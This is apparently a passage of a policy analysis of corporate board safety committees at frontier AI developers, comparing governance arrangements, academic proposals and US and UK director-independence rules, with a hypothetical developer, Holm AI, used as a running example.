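The trust is meant to have five trustees who together know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The trustees choose new trustees, and Anthropic has announced their appointment of Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the trust "continues to look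 like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and Bernanke's appointment fits that description.

Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, which is stricter than any condition the attorneys general set for OpenAI's committee. But the trustees can affect a release only through the directors, whereas OpenAI's committee can refuse to approve one. Suppose Holm AI, the invented developer from earlier, had a trust like Anthropic's, and the trustees thought the release planned for 1 March should wait. They could tell the directors so, but if the directors disagreed, the trustees would have to replace some of them, and the new directors would then have to outvote those who remained. That could take longer than the two weeks available.

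The trust can also be abolished, which would take the consent of all seven of Anthropic's co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders entitled to vote, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". They would have money at stake, since each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion after the company listed.

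Tallarita's scenario, in which the founders abolish the trust, needs all seven of them to agree, so any one of them could prevent it. Even so, trustees who know that the founders could do this may be more selective about when to oppose them. According to thezvi, the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold their special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the trust will take over once enough of them have left.

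Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, separate from the trust. The committee's two members, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term. Neither is an Anthropic manager. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and his arrival gave its appointees a majority on the board, according to Anthropic. Narasimhan has useful experience from years of bringing new medicines through safety trials, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers.

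The members of Anthropic's committee have a different duty from OpenAI's, because they must do the usual balancing of interests even when deciding whether a model is safe. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its mission, so the directors are free to put safety first, but they may also consider the share price. A member of management, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, chairs the board they report to.

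### Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Nvidia announced its National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on 17 November 2026. Its members are Suzanne Nora Johnson, who chairs it, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri, all outside directors. The committee will meet at least four times a year, partly without managers present, and will hire its own experts in law, national security and trade, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Sets Up Board Committee To Oversee National Security, Chip Export Controls*.

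Nvidia's committee oversees who may buy or use the company's chips and whether the company obeys export law. The Accord is about what AI models do, so this is not the committee it calls for, although the chairman of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, mentioned "superintelligence" when he announced it. The circumstances also suggest a focus on export control. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of Nvidia in Congress and new export controls that the Commerce Department had announced the day before. Jensen Huang, who signed the Accord for Nvidia, had resigned as chief executive the previous week.

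The committee's design is worth copying, though. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee as well as to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. If a safety team reported to directors this way, a manager who wanted to ship a model would find it harder to hide bad results from the directors.

Google and Meta already had general risk committees when they signed the Accord. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the Audit and Compliance Committee reviews the main risks to the business, from data security to competition law. Meta's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee has a similar role. Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, has assigned oversight of its responsible-AI work to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. All three arrangements predate the Accord, and the boards may have changed them since.

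A committee that also oversees the company's accounts, lawsuits and data protection can ask hard questions about a model, but it may have little time left for them. Microsoft at least assigns AI to a committee of directors who focus on the company's effect on the public.

xAI's case is peculiar because the board in question is that of SpaceX, which also has rockets and satellites to oversee. SpaceX's stock market listing in June concentrated power in the hands of Elon Musk, its chief executive, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. Musk signed the Accord for xAI. He will therefore have great influence over the choice of any directors who oversee him under it.

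In the table, "executives" means the developer's own managers, and "not reported" means that the sources above do not mention the point, though the company may well have the information.

| Company | Committee | Members | Executives among them | Published charter | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Kolter (chair), Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | None | The attorneys general published its main powers; the memorandum quotes the 2024 board resolution in part | Yes |
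| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Narasimhan, Liddell | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nvidia | National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee; not for model safety | Nora Johnson (chair), Neal, Dabiri | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Google (Alphabet) | Audit and Compliance Committee; general risk | Not reported | None allowed, under exchange rules | Yes | Not reported |
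| Meta | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee; general risk | Not reported | None allowed, under exchange rules | Yes | Not reported |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee; includes responsible AI | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |

### Which committees could satisfy the Accord?

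The White House statement that set the January target for first meetings, as CNA reported it on 3 December, did not name a committee at any of the six signatories.

Anthropic has the simplest task because its safety and risk committee already belongs to the board of the company that trains the models, and it could meet right away. Alphabet and Meta could each give the job to their existing risk committee or create a new one. Nvidia could extend its new committee's remit to cover models as well as chips, so it would not have to search for three outside directors.

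OpenAI has the strongest committee, but it is unclear whether that committee meets the Accord's requirement for a committee of "the board of directors". OpenAI has two boards, and the safety committee is part of the Foundation's board, while OpenAI Group trains and sells the models. The natural reading is that the committee counts, since its authority covers the whole group and it is further removed from shareholders than a committee of the company's board would be. If OpenAI's lawyers read the wording literally and formed a second committee at the company, the new committee would receive the Accord's audit reports while the existing one kept the power to halt a release. The two would then need a reliable way to share information.

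## What have researchers, investors and campaigners proposed?

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), law professors Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI Safety Committee. The committee would have three members, all of them independent directors and experts in AI safety. Other researchers have set out options for companies to choose from. One of the more detailed policy plans of 2026 relies on government examiners and hardly mentions boards.

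### A compulsory committee of three

Fan and Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had each adopted an unusual structure meant to protect a public mission. They took the departure of safety experts from OpenAI as a sign that its pairing of a nonprofit with a business did not work. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. Fan and Nguyen also considered President Biden's executive order on AI, a Senate plan for AI policy and dozens of lawsuits over copyright and privacy, and found that none addressed the problems that had led the companies to invent new structures.

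The resignations suggest that some experts had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders, but they are weaker evidence for having a safety committee. OpenAI set one up that same month and was still in dispute with dismissed safety staff in autumn 2026.

Fan and Nguyen's proposed committee would stay informed about AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation", with help from experts inside and outside the company. It would recommend compliance rules to the full board, require regular audits and hold managers to the rules. Its listed duties do not include stopping a release, which OpenAI's committee can do, so it would be weaker. It would also have a different purpose. Fan and Nguyen expect it to make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", whereas the attorneys general told OpenAI's committee not to consider shareholders' financial interests.

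Neither of the two existing safety committees would clearly pass. Anthropic's has only two members, neither of them an AI researcher, and OpenAI's probably has five, of whom only two are AI researchers. Holm AI, the invented developer, would have been in breach even before its computer scientist resigned on 12 February, because the committee's other two members were a cyber-defence official and a hospital executive.

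Fan and Nguyen do not define "independent", but their history of OpenAI's board shows why a definition is needed. US nonprofits file an annual tax return that states how many of their directors are independent. OpenAI's return for 2018 listed six out of eight, but Fan and Nguyen could find only seven directors, four of whom did not work for the company. The return for 2020 listed four, while Fan and Nguyen, who treated anyone who was not an employee as independent, counted five. Two of those five, Holden Karnofsky and Reid Hoffman, later left the board over possible conflicts of interest that this test would have missed. Karnofsky's wife was helping to start Anthropic, and Hoffman had investments that might have clashed with his role.

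To help companies find candidates, the proposal would have the NVCA, the trade association of US venture capital firms, keep a list on its website of AI researchers willing to serve, on the grounds that everyone in the venture capital world knows everyone else. But in a world that small, few people have no ties to the company, and investors would be keeping the list. The proposal would also allow researchers from other AI companies, who might own shares in a competitor.

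### Investors and their seats

Investors in a start-up often protect themselves by joining its board. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms ask for seats in return for their money, and that a firm with enough seats can influence which managers the company hires, what it pays them and whether it is sold. These directors are not employees, so they pass the loosest test of independence, but they have a large financial interest in an early release. Holm's board faced this problem when it proposed a fund partner for the empty seat.

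If investors' representatives don't count as independent, a start-up needs three more directors who are neither founders nor investors. Adding them would change the balance of power on a small board, because directors on the safety committee also vote on the board's other decisions. Investors might resist the rule for that reason even if they didn't object to safety checks.

Investors in listed companies need information more than a seat, and the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked for that information in 2025.

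### What the law would have to say

Fan and Nguyen model their committee on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, and they cite an SEC regulation as the source of the requirement to have these committees. The passages they quote are disclosure rules, which require a company to "state whether or not" it has the committees and to identify any member who is not independent. Stock exchanges impose the duty to have an independent audit committee, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A state legislature that copied the SEC's wording would therefore make developers disclose whether they have a safety committee without requiring them to have one.

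A state company law could cover private companies, which is a clear advantage over exchange rules. But the proposal is for start-ups, so it would leave out Google and Meta. The authors accept that the committee would use money young companies need for building models, but think the danger justifies the cost. Neither California nor New York took up the idea in its later law on frontier developers.

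Fan and Nguyen set no deadline for replacing a member who leaves. Anthropic's outline for a law on developers' safety framework duties would let the attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations of those duties, but would give companies a "30-day right to cure". The outline does not deal with committee vacancies, though a vacancy might count as a breach if the framework promised a committee of a certain size. At Holm, thirty days from the resignation would end on 14 March, nearly two weeks after the release.

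### Earlier work on ethics boards

Researchers were thinking about similar bodies before any big developer had a board safety committee. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) defined an ethics board as a group "intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Its members are usually employees of the company or outsiders under contract, not directors. Schuett and colleagues examined how each of a company's design choices would affect the board's ability to reduce risks to the public. They were much less interested in risks to the company itself, which distinguishes their work from Fan and Nguyen's.

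They saw a trade-off between information and independence in the choice of legal form. A group of employees knows how the company works and whom to ask, but managers or directors can disband it at any time. An outside body can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding. The main example is Meta's Oversight Board. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that hires the board's members. Even then, Meta could ignore a decision and accept the consequences of breaking the contract.

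A committee of directors avoids some of this trade-off because its members can demand information and may already share the power to run the company. But it is as vulnerable to being disbanded as a group of employees, because a board that creates a committee can usually dissolve it.

Schuett and his co-authors set no minimum size. The boards they looked at had between seven and 22 members, and as a rule of thumb they suggested that a board with more cases needs more members. Larger boards can look at each case in more detail and bring in more points of view, while smaller ones reach agreement more easily and are easier to fill with qualified people. They also warned that a conflict of interest does more damage on a small board. On a committee of three, one member with a conflict holds a third of the votes.

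They were more definite about appointments and removals. They thought the first members mattered most; Google had closed an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. A special committee with time and expertise should often choose the first members, they argued, and the board should then choose their successors. Removing a member should require a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and more than a simple majority. The company should never be able to remove someone for a decision it disliked.

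Members can also leave in protest. Nine of the eleven people on the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Resigning together attracts attention, but it can leave too few members to hold a vote. Schuett and his co-authors point out that decisions taken without a quorum may be void, and that a quorum set too high makes it hard to decide anything. Being unable to decide would suit a committee whose approval the company needs before releasing a model, because the release would be delayed, but it would be dangerous for a committee that has to vote to stop a release.

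### What experts thought in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts whether AI companies should have a board committee for risk. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate fifty practices, and 51 responded, about half of them from AI companies. The question about the committee was optional, and 37 people answered it.

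Thirty of the 37 agreed, 20 of them strongly. Two disagreed strongly, one was neutral and four did not know. The table compares this result with the results for some related practices.

| Practice | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models before release | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Outside audits of the company's governance | 37 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
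| Internal audit team reporting directly to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

Support for the committee was broad, but a little below the average of 85.2% across the survey's fifty practices. The authors suspect agreement was so high partly because they described the practices in general terms. The statement about the committee called for "a permanent committee within the board of directors" to oversee risk management. It did not mention independence, size or expertise, so someone who wanted three outside scientists and someone who would accept the chief executive and two close associates could both agree with it.

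One respondent suggested an independent board of directors with technical expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put benefits to society above profit. The suggestion was one of fifty extra ideas that the survey did not put to a vote.

The sample also limits what the results show. The authors chose people they regarded as leading experts, most of whom already worked on AI safety or governance, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. The survey is decent evidence that board committees were a mainstream idea in that field by May 2023. At that time, the authors could find no public sign that any leading AI company had one.

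### Getting information to the committee

The internal audit team in the table would be independent of senior management and have a direct line to the board. That line matters because a board committee may otherwise see only the cases that others send it. A Lawfare article described OpenAI's process at about the time the company's safety committee became independent. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case on to the company's leaders and the board. The article said the new committee would probably sit at the top of this chain. If so, it could overrule managers only on the cases that the Safety Advisory Group sent on.

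*Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs*, a research agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the design of committees among its open questions and asks how committees can challenge a company's policies in a way that is "informed, independent and actionable". A committee could easily have one of these qualities without the others. Its outside members might be poorly informed because they see only what managers send them, or they might be well informed but able to do little more than object because they have no power over a release.

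Some proposals would put a safety committee's work outside the board. *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, published by Tech Policy Press, urges frontier developers to consider independent bodies that decide particular cases and publish their reasons. Members would serve staggered fixed terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. It could not withdraw the funding and would have to respond publicly even to non-binding recommendations.

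Most of these protections could also work for a board safety committee, and published reasons would address the complaint that nobody can see whether OpenAI's committee ever objects. Fixed terms are harder to transfer because a committee member is also a director, and guaranteeing her place on the committee does little to protect her if the shareholders can vote her off the board.

### Government examiners instead of boards

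Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a policy group that campaigns for federal rules on AI. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it sets six minimum conditions for a federal law, including compulsory standards, testing before release and independent checks that companies meet the standards. None of the six concerns a company's board.

ARI's fuller plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would apply to developers that have used at least 10^26 operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in a year. Each developer would have to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows the framework and whether the framework is good enough. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model for 72 hours, or longer if they applied to a court.

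ARI borrowed much of this from finance. The examiners would work like the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks, and AI companies would report on the automation of their research much as listed companies report to investors. Private testing firms might eventually share the work, and the government would supervise them as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created that board, also required independent audit committees, but ARI did not take up that idea.

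The omission fits ARI's accusation that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. A committee that the company appoints would probably not reassure ARI much. Inside the company, ARI relies on the named officer, who would normally answer to the chief executive. A committee of directors would be better placed to disagree with the chief executive.

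ARI's proposed rules for private testers could also inform rules for directors. Developers would pay testing fees into a fund run by the regulator, no tester could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and staff would face limits on moving between jobs at testers and developers. A similar cap could apply to a committee member's income, since a director who relies on one company for most of her income has a good reason to avoid displeasing it.

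### The case against a mandate

The newsletter AI Central objects that turning the Accord into law would favour the companies that signed it. It says these companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, while smaller competitors and developers of freely downloadable models would have to build these from nothing. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has called the big developers' safety campaign a "moat" to keep competitors out.

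The survey provides weak evidence in the same direction. People at AI companies rated the board risk committee 1.61 on average, on a scale from minus 2 to 2, compared with 1.17 in civil society and 1.00 in universities. But so few people answered that these differences could easily be due to chance, and Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice.

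AI Central overstates how ready the signatories are. Nvidia's new committee deals with exports, and no report shows that xAI or SpaceX has a safety committee. The argument is also stronger against compulsory testing than against a committee, which is fairly cheap. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 per meeting. With two meetings a year, three members would have cost $45,000 a year plus travel. Company directors expect much higher fees, but these would still be small compared with the $100 million in training costs at which ARI's rules would begin to apply.

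The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem for small companies. If every member must be an AI safety expert, as Fan and Nguyen propose, the richest developers can hire the best-known candidates, while a start-up may struggle to find three experts. Most start-ups would be protected by a spending threshold like ARI's, or by a rule that requires only one expert and allows the other members to have different skills.

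There is also a case for letting boards choose their own structure. Schuett and colleagues' work on ethics boards gives this some support, because they expected different boards to need different expertise and thought a board's size should depend on its workload. A company that releases one model a year may not need the same committee as one that releases a model every month. This is a good reason to let the company with more frequent releases appoint more members or hold more meetings, but it doesn't justify putting the chief executive on the committee at either company.

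## Who should count as an independent member?

Fan and Nguyen want three independent directors on every AI start-up's safety committee but do not define "independent". Stock exchanges, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the UK's governance code and Delaware's courts all have tests of independence that could be borrowed, but these mostly concern whether a director can stand up to the company's managers. A safety committee member must also stand up to investors, suppliers and anyone else who would profit from an early release, and may have to set aside her own financial interest. The existing tests cover these conflicts much less well.

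### The stock exchanges' tests

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has a two-part test for independence. The board must first decide that a director has no "material relationship" with the company, either directly or through an organisation that deals with it. The director must then pass a set of bright-line tests, which can disqualify her even if the board considers her independent.

A director fails the independence test if she has worked for the company in the last three years, or if a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time. She also fails if she or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of those three years, not counting directors' fees and pensions for past work. Other tests cover ties to the company's auditor and cases where one of the company's executives helps set the director's pay at another company.

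Under the last bright-line test, a director isn't independent if she works for a company whose payments to or from the listed company exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of her employer's revenue in any of the last three financial years.

The NYSE counts anyone who shares a director's home, apart from domestic staff, as immediate family, so a researcher could fail the independence test because her housemate is an executive at the AI developer. However, a director who serves as interim chief executive can count as independent again as soon as he steps down.

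Nasdaq uses the same three-year period and $120,000 limit. Its limit on business ties is 5% of the *recipient's* revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater. That limit applies only to directors who are partners, controlling shareholders or executive officers of the other company, so it doesn't disqualify a director who is a more junior employee there.

### The stricter test for audit committees

Members of a listed company's audit committee must also meet the SEC's Rule 10A-3, which appears as *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Apart from her pay as a director, a member may not accept "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, however small. A professor who earns $50,000 a year advising a developer's safety team could pass the NYSE's payment test but would fail the SEC's.

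The ban also covers fees paid to the member's spouse, her young children, or a firm in which she is a partner or executive, if the firm provides accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services. Nor may she be an "affiliated person", meaning someone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A person who owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares and is not an executive officer is not deemed to control the company. Above 10%, control depends on the facts.

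The SEC's fee ban covers only current relationships, as FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* explains, so the professor could end her contract on Friday and join the committee on Monday. A rule for safety committees could close this gap by combining the ban with the exchanges' three-year look-back period.

### The British list

The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* covers more kinds of tie than the American rules do, including share options, close family ties with any director or senior employee, significant links with other directors through other companies, representing a significant shareholder, and more than nine years on the board. The nine-year limit is there because a director can become too comfortable with managers even without a financial tie.

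The Code is also the easiest to depart from. A board may still call a director independent when one of these circumstances applies, if it clearly explains why. According to the FRC, the listed companies the Code covers may depart from it but must disclose and explain any departure. A drafter who wanted to use the British list for a safety committee would probably have to make at least part of it binding.

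| Test | Former employees | Payments to the director | Employer's business with the company | Shares in the company | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | Three years | Over $120,000 in twelve months, within the last three years | Over $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater | No bar by themselves | Not independent |
| Nasdaq | Three years | Same as NYSE | Over $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater | No bar by themselves | Not independent |
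| SEC Rule 10A-3 | No look-back | Any fee beyond board pay | Only accounting, consulting, legal and financial services | Safe up to 10% of a voting class; above that, depends on control | May not sit on the audit committee |
| UK Code | Five years | Any pay beyond a director's fee | Any material relationship in the last three years | Flags share options and representatives of significant shareholders | Board may still call the director independent if it explains why |

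### Friendship and obligation in Delaware

Delaware's courts consider whether a director is grateful to the person whose conduct is in question, because they look at the whole relationship between the two. None of the American bright-line rules for independence covers gratitude.

The best illustration is *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries made many people ill and killed three, and a shareholder sued on the company's behalf. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed in a unanimous opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). The case is better known for its ruling on the board's duty to monitor safety, but the claim against the managers depended on whether one director was independent.

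A shareholder who wants to sue in the company's name must normally ask the board first, unless there is good reason to doubt that enough directors could consider the request impartially. According to Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, the shareholder in the Blue Bell case needed to cast doubt on eight directors, and the lower court thought he had done so for seven. The eighth was W.J. Rankin, the company's retired finance chief.

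Rankin had spent decades at the company, and the Kruse family had promoted him. A local fundraising campaign had led to a building being named after him. The defendants argued that he had retired, that these were ordinary business ties and that he had once voted against Paul Kruse, the chief executive. Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), says the Delaware Supreme Court still found reasonable doubt that he could decide impartially whether to sue Kruse. Kramer Levin's *A Delayed Look at the Delaware Supreme Court Decision* quotes the court as saying that the law can't ignore motives such as "love, friendship and collegiality".

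Three years after retiring, Rankin would have passed the NYSE's employment test. He no longer depended on the Kruses for a salary, but he owed them much of his career. Some of the people best qualified to oversee a developer's safety will be in a similar position because they worked for its founders or began their careers under them.

Business friendships can also count against a director's independence. *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Director Independence* (Micheletti, Welch and Lynch, 2017) reports that the court in *Sandys v. Pincus* found certain directors of the games company Zynga were not independent because of their ties to its founder, Mark Pincus, and to another director, Reid Hoffman, who later left OpenAI's board over possible conflicts. The ties included past investments, service on a company board and part-ownership of an aeroplane. But Kramer Levin also list a 2021 case in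 which a Facebook director counted as independent of Mark Zuckerberg even though he ran Netflix, which had bought advertising from Facebook.

Delaware's approach would be hard to use as a membership rule. A court examines independence only after somebody sues, so Holm AI's board could not get a ruling in February on whether its candidate may vote in March. Whether a director counts as independent also depends on the decision at hand. Rankin, for example, might have been able to judge a dispute with a milk supplier fairly. A safety committee needs members whom outsiders can check before they start, and who remain suitable for years.

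An independence rule could require each candidate to list her friendships, past jobs and joint investments with the developer's executives, and require the board to explain in writing why none of these ties would affect her judgement. Boards will tend to be generous to their own candidates, but a written explanation is harder to defend if it omits a tie, such as an aeroplane the candidate shares with an executive.

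### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware's courts already took some account of whether a board had classed a director as independent under the stock exchange's rules, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) notes in its discussion of *Sandys*. In that case, Zynga's board had not classed two of its directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court counted this against them.

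In March 2025 Delaware went much further by amending section 144 of its company law, which covers transactions where directors, officers or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. If the board of a listed company decides that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts must now presume that she is disinterested in a transaction to which she is not a party. If the conflict involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the criteria to her ties with that shareholder. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship. Under the amendment, nomination by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence against a director.

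A listed company's director who passes the exchange's test therefore starts with a strong presumption of independence in court, and a gap in the exchange's rules can become a gap in Delaware law too. Facts like Rankin's might still overcome the presumption, but a plaintiff would probably need more of them, in more detail, at the start of a case.

Private companies do not get this presumption. Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out that Blue Bell was itself a private company, so the older inquiry is still the natural starting point at OpenAI or Holm. Section 144 is also about particular transactions. A decision to release a model usually does not involve a deal with a director or controlling shareholder, so the section may have little bearing on most of a safety committee's work.

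### An executive from a cloud company

Suppose a developer with $4 billion in revenue pays a cloud company $300 million a year for computing power. The cloud company has revenue of $100 billion. One of its executive officers joins the developer's safety committee.

The NYSE's limit is 2% of the cloud company's revenue, or $2 billion. The payments are $300 million, or 0.3%, so she passes easily. She also passes under Nasdaq's rule, which sets the limit at 5% of the recipient's revenue, or $5 billion. If she worked for a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue, the NYSE's limit would fall to $200 million and the same payments would disqualify her. The rule is most lenient towards the biggest suppliers, which are often the hardest for a developer to replace.

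Rule 10A-3 doesn't stop her either. It bans fees of any size, but its list of services doesn't include cloud computing. The result might change if the contract also covered consulting, for example if the cloud company's engineers advised the developer on how to run its training. Even a $50,000 consulting fee could then disqualify her, because she would be an executive of a firm that provides consulting services to the developer. That would be an odd result, given that $300 million of computing doesn't disqualify her.

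Under the UK Code, she would probably count as a senior employee of a body that has a material business relationship with the company, so the board would have to explain why it still considered her independent.

A Delaware court would want to know much more about her, including her job and her history with the developer's chief executive. The $300 million may be a large part of her division's sales and affect her bonus if she runs the division that sells computing power to AI companies, but it may make no difference to her pay if she runs the legal department. If the developer were listed, the 2025 presumption would help her in a dispute that section 144 covered, though she would find it harder to qualify as independent if the dispute were about the cloud contract itself.

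The simplest repair would be to measure the payments against the revenue of *either* company. Three hundred million dollars is 7.5% of the developer's revenue, so a 2% limit would disqualify her. That seems right, because a successful release would probably increase the developer's need for computing power, which her employer sells.

### Other ties at AI developers

Holm's candidate for its empty seat is a partner in an investment fund that owns 8% of the company. The NYSE's bright-line tests don't exclude her, and Rule 10A-3 probably doesn't either. The rule's 10% safe harbour applies to each class of voting shares, however, and start-ups often sell investors a separate class. A fund with 8% of the company could hold far more than 10% of that class. The safe harbour would then not apply, and the question would be whether the fund controls Holm, which it probably doesn't with 8%. Her independence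 would be in question under the UK Code if 8% counts as a significant holding. A Delaware court might doubt her impartiality in a case that affected her fund, but only after the event.

A rule for safety committees could exclude the partners, employees and nominees of any investor with a stake of more than 5%. The rule should apply only to those who nominate directors to protect a financial interest. Otherwise it might exclude the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects, even though the trustees may not own a stake.

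Some investors are also suppliers. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power. Under Rule 10A-3, an executive officer of a company that controls the developer counts as an affiliate, but a supplier with a minority stake will seldom have control. Large suppliers also tend to serve several developers, so an executive at one might hear about a rival's plans, or might prefer the rival to release first because the rival is a bigger customer. None of the bright-line rules covers these conflicts. A rule could exclude directors and employees of any company that provides more than a tenth of the developer's computing power, whatever that company's revenue.

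Nasdaq's rule can be stricter than the NYSE's when the other company is a customer. Suppose a company with $100 billion in revenue pays $300 million to a developer with $4 billion in revenue. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue, here $200 million, so an executive officer of the customer would fail its test. She would pass the NYSE's, which uses the customer's revenue. A limit of 2% of either company's revenue would disqualify her. Someone who only owns shares in the customer would still pass the NYSE's bright-line test, which covers only employees and the relatives of executives. The board must consider such a shareholding when it decides whether a material relationship exists, and the UK Code also mentions shareholders. A safety rule could also disqualify anyone who owns more than 5% of a large customer.

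The rules have a larger gap on directors' ties to rival companies. A director can hold a stake in a competing developer and still pass every American bright-line test. The UK Code's open-ended list doesn't mention such stakes either. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. It doesn't cover shareholdings or a spouse's role, so it would not have applied when Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board while his wife was helping to start Anthropic.

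A member with a stake in a rival may want to delay a release, a conflict that people who care about safety might overlook. If the committee delayed models for a competitor's benefit, the engineers who bring it their findings would soon stop trusting it. A rule could ban members and their spouses from working for another frontier developer or holding its shares directly. The rule would have to exempt diversified funds, since nearly every pension fund owns some Alphabet and Nvidia.

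When a charity controls a developer, some directors may sit on both boards, as at OpenAI. Rule 10A-3 expressly allows a committee member to serve on an affiliate's board if she is otherwise independent of both companies and receives only ordinary directors' pay. The NYSE doesn't count directors' fees against independence either. These rules make sense when the two boards have similar aims, but work badly when one is supposed to check the other. A Delaware court would expect such a director to be fully loyal to both companies, which doesn't help her if their interests conflict. California's terms keep the chair of OpenAI's safety committee off the company's board. A general rule could apply the same condition to a majority of the committee's members.

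Donations also matter, because universities and nonprofits employ many of the outside experts on AI safety. The NYSE does not treat a gift to a tax-exempt organisation as a payment for business. A developer could give $50 million to a university whose president sits on its safety committee, and no bright-line test would disqualify her. The company would have to disclose the gift if it exceeded $1 million or 2% of the university's revenue, whichever is greater. It would not have to disclose a gift to the laboratory of a professor on the committee, because she isn't one of the university's executives. A rule could count gifts to a member's own department as payments to her employer.

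### Should a safety overseer own shares?

The NYSE does not regard owning "even a significant amount of stock, by itself" as a bar to independence, because it is concerned with independence from management. This makes sense for most committees. Shareholders lose money when managers overpay themselves or falsify the accounts, so a director with a large holding has good reason to watch managers closely. Many companies require directors to own stock. Meta, for example, requires directors who are not employees to own at least $750,000 of its stock.

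That figure comes from *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), in which a Meta shareholder argued that the directors' large holdings gave them a reason to raise the company's value at the expense of the wider economy, in which most of its investors also had a stake. Laster dismissed the claim. He held that directors owe their duties to the shareholders as investors in that one company, so Delaware law did not treat the directors' holdings as the conflict the plaintiff described. He accepted that a company can profit by imposing costs on others, as a polluting factory does, but left the remedy to other laws or the company's own charter.

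Delaware law is similar for public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against other interests. Under the statute, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in making that decision.

A safety committee exists largely to prevent harm to people outside the company, so the usual argument for members owning shares becomes an argument against it. Suppose Holm is worth $2 billion and a committee member owns $5 million of its shares. Releasing the new model has a 99% chance of raising the company's value by 10% and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys Holm and leaves other people with $50 billion of losses that nobody will repay.

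The member can expect to gain about $445,000 from the release, which is 99% of $500,000 minus 1% of $5 million. The shareholders as a group can expect to gain $178 million, and everyone else can expect to lose $500 million. The release therefore has an expected net loss of $322 million, but she still benefits because she can't lose more than her shares are worth. Share options make this problem worse, because she gains when the share price rises and loses little when it falls.

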